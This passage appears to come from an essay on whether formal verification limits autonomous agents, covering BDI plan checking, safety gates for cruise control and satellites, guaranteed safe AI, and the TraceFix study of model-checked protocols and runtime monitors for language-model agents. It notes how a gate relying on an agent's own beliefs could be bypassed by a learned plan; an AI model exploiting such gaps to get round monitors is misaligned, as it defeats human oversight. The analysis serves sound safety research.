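Learned plans are a more serious problem because they change the program that the checker examined. Agiollo and Omicini note that in most BDI systems the plans are fixed in advance and the agent does not compute them. Fixed plans make an exhaustive check possible, but they also leave the agent with no response to a situation its programmers did not foresee, which is one reason to let it learn.

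Adding a plan to a verified agent can invalidate the proof. The cruise-control agent accelerates only if it believes the distance ahead is safe, because both plans that make it accelerate require that belief. Suppose it learns from its driver to accelerate whenever the car ahead pulls away. If the learned plan's guard does not include `safe`, the agent can accelerate without that belief, even though the original plans are unchanged and still correct.

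One option is to repeat the check for each new plan. This could be just about practical for a satellite that orbits in about 90 minutes and is within reach of a ground station for 5 to 15 minutes on each pass. The satellite could send down a new plan on one pass, a laptop on the ground could repeat the 79-minute check, and the station could approve the plan on the next pass. But the satellite may need an emergency plan sooner, and each new plan can also make the next check longer.

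Dennis and colleagues suggest building such techniques into the agent's own reasoning, so that it can assess whether a new plan would violate its safety constraints. They also want guarantees that an agent stays within certain bounds whatever plans it acquires. They leave both to future work and mention only initial steps.

For some requirements, a guarantee of the second kind is easy to build. Engineers could place a gate between the cruise-control agent and the engine, a small program that passes on the command to accelerate only if the distance is safe. The car then never accelerates at an unsafe distance, whatever plans the agent has, and a proof about the gate does not need to cover the agent. The gate would have to take `safe` directly from the sensors, because plans can add beliefs, and a learned plan that added `safe` on its own would get past a gate that relied on the agent's beliefs.

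This is a good reply to the third step, because the proof covers the learned plans without relying on any of the distinctions they make. But it works only for requirements that forbid something. A gate cannot make a bad plan achieve its goal. The KeYmaera proof for cruise control also requires the car to brake when it is too close, and a gate that only blocks commands cannot make it do so. The gate would need its own braking rule, and each such rule moves another decision out of the agent and back into code written in advance.

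*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement for agents whose plans come from a generative model. In its main example, an agent looks after the electric power systems of a fleet of vehicles. When a battery overheats, the model proposes a cause and a series of steps. Other components check the steps against rules and limits, run a simulation, and allow only reversible actions such as reducing the vehicle's power. If any check fails, the agent does nothing to the vehicle and calls a human.

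These checks limit the damage from a bad plan without restricting what the model can propose. But they may also block a good plan because it is unusual. How often this happens depends on how well the rules distinguish harmful plans from unfamiliar ones.

### Who decides what may be deployed

The last step of the argument concerns rules and institutions rather than computation. Regulators set essential requirements for aircraft, healthcare and other safety-critical uses, and developers often have to verify their systems against them. Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe this as part of certification in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*. Industry can be strict even without a regulator. Winikoff quotes a report on an agent system for steel production that performed very well in all its tests. According to the report, releasing the system would still have required testing every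 steel recipe with every configuration of cooling boxes.

In practice, these demands often stop short of requiring proof before deployment. The same report describes another application that relied on practical experiments, without a proof that the agents' negotiation could not get stuck in a loop. A set of principles for autonomous robots, written partly by representatives of the UK's nuclear regulator, says that autonomous components should be "as transparent and verifiable as possible", which leaves room for a component that no tool can check exhaustively.

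Winikoff argues that formal verification alone is too narrow a basis for trusting an agent. Verification shows that software meets its specification, but someone must also confirm that the specification matches what users need, which is called validation. Winikoff accepts that formal methods are useful and proposes combining proof with testing. In 2010, he also objected that the programs verified so far were "toy" programs, such as a six-line contract net with three agents. The satellite program addresses part of his criticism, because its developers wrote it for a real project, but not his point about specifications.

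Verification researchers have moved in the same direction. *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes using run-time verification, other formal methods and simulation-based testing together. If a regulator accepts such a combination, an agent can include parts that are too large to check exhaustively, and the demand for verifiability no longer strictly limits what the agent can do.

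A defender of the argument can reply that the combination is only as reliable as its least reliable part. The satellite program had passed simulation and hardware tests before AJPF found the missing plans, so tests of an unverified part may miss similar mistakes. A regulator who cannot tolerate such mistakes may still insist on proof, and the cap then applies to the parts that need proof. Refusing deployment also has drawbacks, because a satellite without an agent has to wait for a ground station to come into view before anyone can respond to a ruptured fuel line.

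### Guarantees about the world

The guarantees discussed so far concern the agent's decisions. Some researchers also want guarantees about its effects on the world. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach they named guaranteed safe AI. It requires a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves, relative to the model, that the system meets the specification.

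Andrew Dickson argued the same year that we should not expect formal verification to provide strong guarantees of this kind. A proof applies to symbols, not the physical world, so it is only as good as its model of that world. Many of the threats people worry about most are too complex to model accurately.

If the stronger demand on the route planner is that satellites never collide, the checker can no longer treat every route as `plan`. The model has to include orbits, thrust and the positions of other satellites, which the 33-state model leaves out. The verifier then has more to check when the planner produces more varied routes, so the first step of the argument regains much of its force.

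However, engineers can verify the planner's routes without verifying the planner. A route is a list of positions and times. A short program could calculate the distance between the satellite's route and those of its neighbours, and reject any route that brings two satellites too close together. The computation this test needs depends on the length of the route and the number of neighbours, not on how the planner found the route, so the planner could be a neural network that nobody understands.

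When each result is checked in this way, the work of verification does not depend on the planner's capability, but only if recognising a bad result is easier than finding a good one. This is probably true for satellite routes. Nobody has a short test of whether a plan to reorganise a hospital will leave patients worse off, and Dickson's objection is strongest in such cases. Even the satellite test assumes that neighbouring satellites follow their predicted routes and that the thrusters perform as expected.

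### A test on language-model agents

Agents built on large language models are a hard case for this argument because they handle a far wider range of situations than any program in AJPF, and nobody can list their internal states. Many of them operate without formal checks. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *TraceFix* that the main frameworks for running several such agents together describe coordination in prompts and workflow graphs, without exhaustively checking that it is correct.

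TraceFix checks only how the agents coordinate. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of a task and lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels they use to send messages. It then writes a small program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation for concurrent algorithms. The program specifies when the agent sends or receives a message and when it locks or releases a resource. A model checker, TLC, searches every ordering of these steps. If TLC finds a fault, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the program, and TLC checks it again.

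Xia and colleagues ran this process on 48 tasks, from research papers to semiconductor manufacturing, with between three and seven agents each. The results were as follows:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks that passed in the end | 48 of 48 |
| Passed at the first attempt | 30 |
| Most repairs on one task | 4 |
| Number of states | 30 to 7.7 million |
| Checking time | under 60 seconds each, with a median below 1 second |

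The largest protocol, for seven agents writing a survey, took 45 seconds. In one early version, a central agent could finish before another had completed its revisions, which left three more stuck. TLC found the fault, and the protocol passed after two repairs.

TLC handled about 170,000 states per second on this protocol, while AJPF took 0.15 to 0.45 seconds per state on the satellite program. The two tools count states differently, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. TLC also does much less computation, because it checks a short model of each agent and never runs the language model.

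That model leaves out nearly everything that makes the agents capable. For example, one agent might review a draft and either approve it or ask for changes. In PlusCal, this is a free choice between two branches, and TLC confirms that neither can leave the other agents stuck. TLC does not check whether the reviewer approves a draft full of errors. It also does not check that the work ever ends, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting drafts. The search covers only states within the chosen limits, which by default allow up to three unread messages in each channel.

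The number of states is a poor measure of how much agents can do. In the dining philosophers benchmark, a standard puzzle in which neighbours share forks, seven agents that only think and eat have 867,000 states, while three agents running a software release pipeline have 30.

Xia and colleagues also ran what amounts to the route-planner thought experiment. They gave the same verified protocols, with the same state counts, to two OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini and the weaker GPT-5 nano. Switching to the weaker model lowered the agents' average score by about 15 percentage points when software enforced at least part of the protocol, and by 30 to 36 points when nothing enforced it. Capability changed a great deal while the verified part stayed the same, and the verified part also made the weaker model more useful.

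The guarantee itself is weaker than for a BDI program. An interpreter executes a BDI agent's plans exactly as written, but a language model receives its verified steps as text in a prompt and may not follow them. Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the agents, using GPT-5 mini and 432 runs for each:

| How the agents ran | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
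|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt; a monitor rejects messages and locks outside the agreed list | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt; no such monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all messages and locks for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

A deadlock, in which every agent is waiting and none can act, differs from a livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress. TLC had shown that none of the protocols could deadlock, yet 8.8% of the monitored runs got stuck. Xia and colleagues attribute this to agents taking steps out of order, which the monitor does not prevent.

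These figures contradict the simplest version of the argument, since agents with a verified protocol and a monitor completed far more tasks than agents with neither. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, with the same monitor throughout, protocols that had passed TLC also did better, getting stuck in 14.1% of runs, compared with 31.1% for protocols that had not. However, Xia and colleagues designed the benchmark themselves, and both models in these runs were small, so the gains may differ for stronger agents.

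The mediator is better evidence for a limit. It halved the share of runs that got stuck but also nearly halved the share that met every objective. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt and the agents could not improvise. The loss came from strictly enforcing a protocol that did not cover the failure, rather than from the checking.

Adding the missing responses to the protocol would bring back what made it difficult to check. In five of the 29 repairs, TLC had run out of time, always on a hard task with retry loops and many branches. These repairs allowed fewer waiting messages or simplified the retries in the model, while the simulated task kept the original retries. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this can remove coordination the task was supposed to include. On the tasks that had timed out, the benefit of a verified protocol was mixed, and on one it disappeared.

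This is the third step of the argument in practice. As with the platoon, the check became too large when the model included what agents should do after something goes wrong. Recovery multiplies states because a failure can occur at almost any point and the agent then has to continue from there. A demand for verification is therefore most likely to restrict an agent's responses to failure, which are the responses engineers most need to include.
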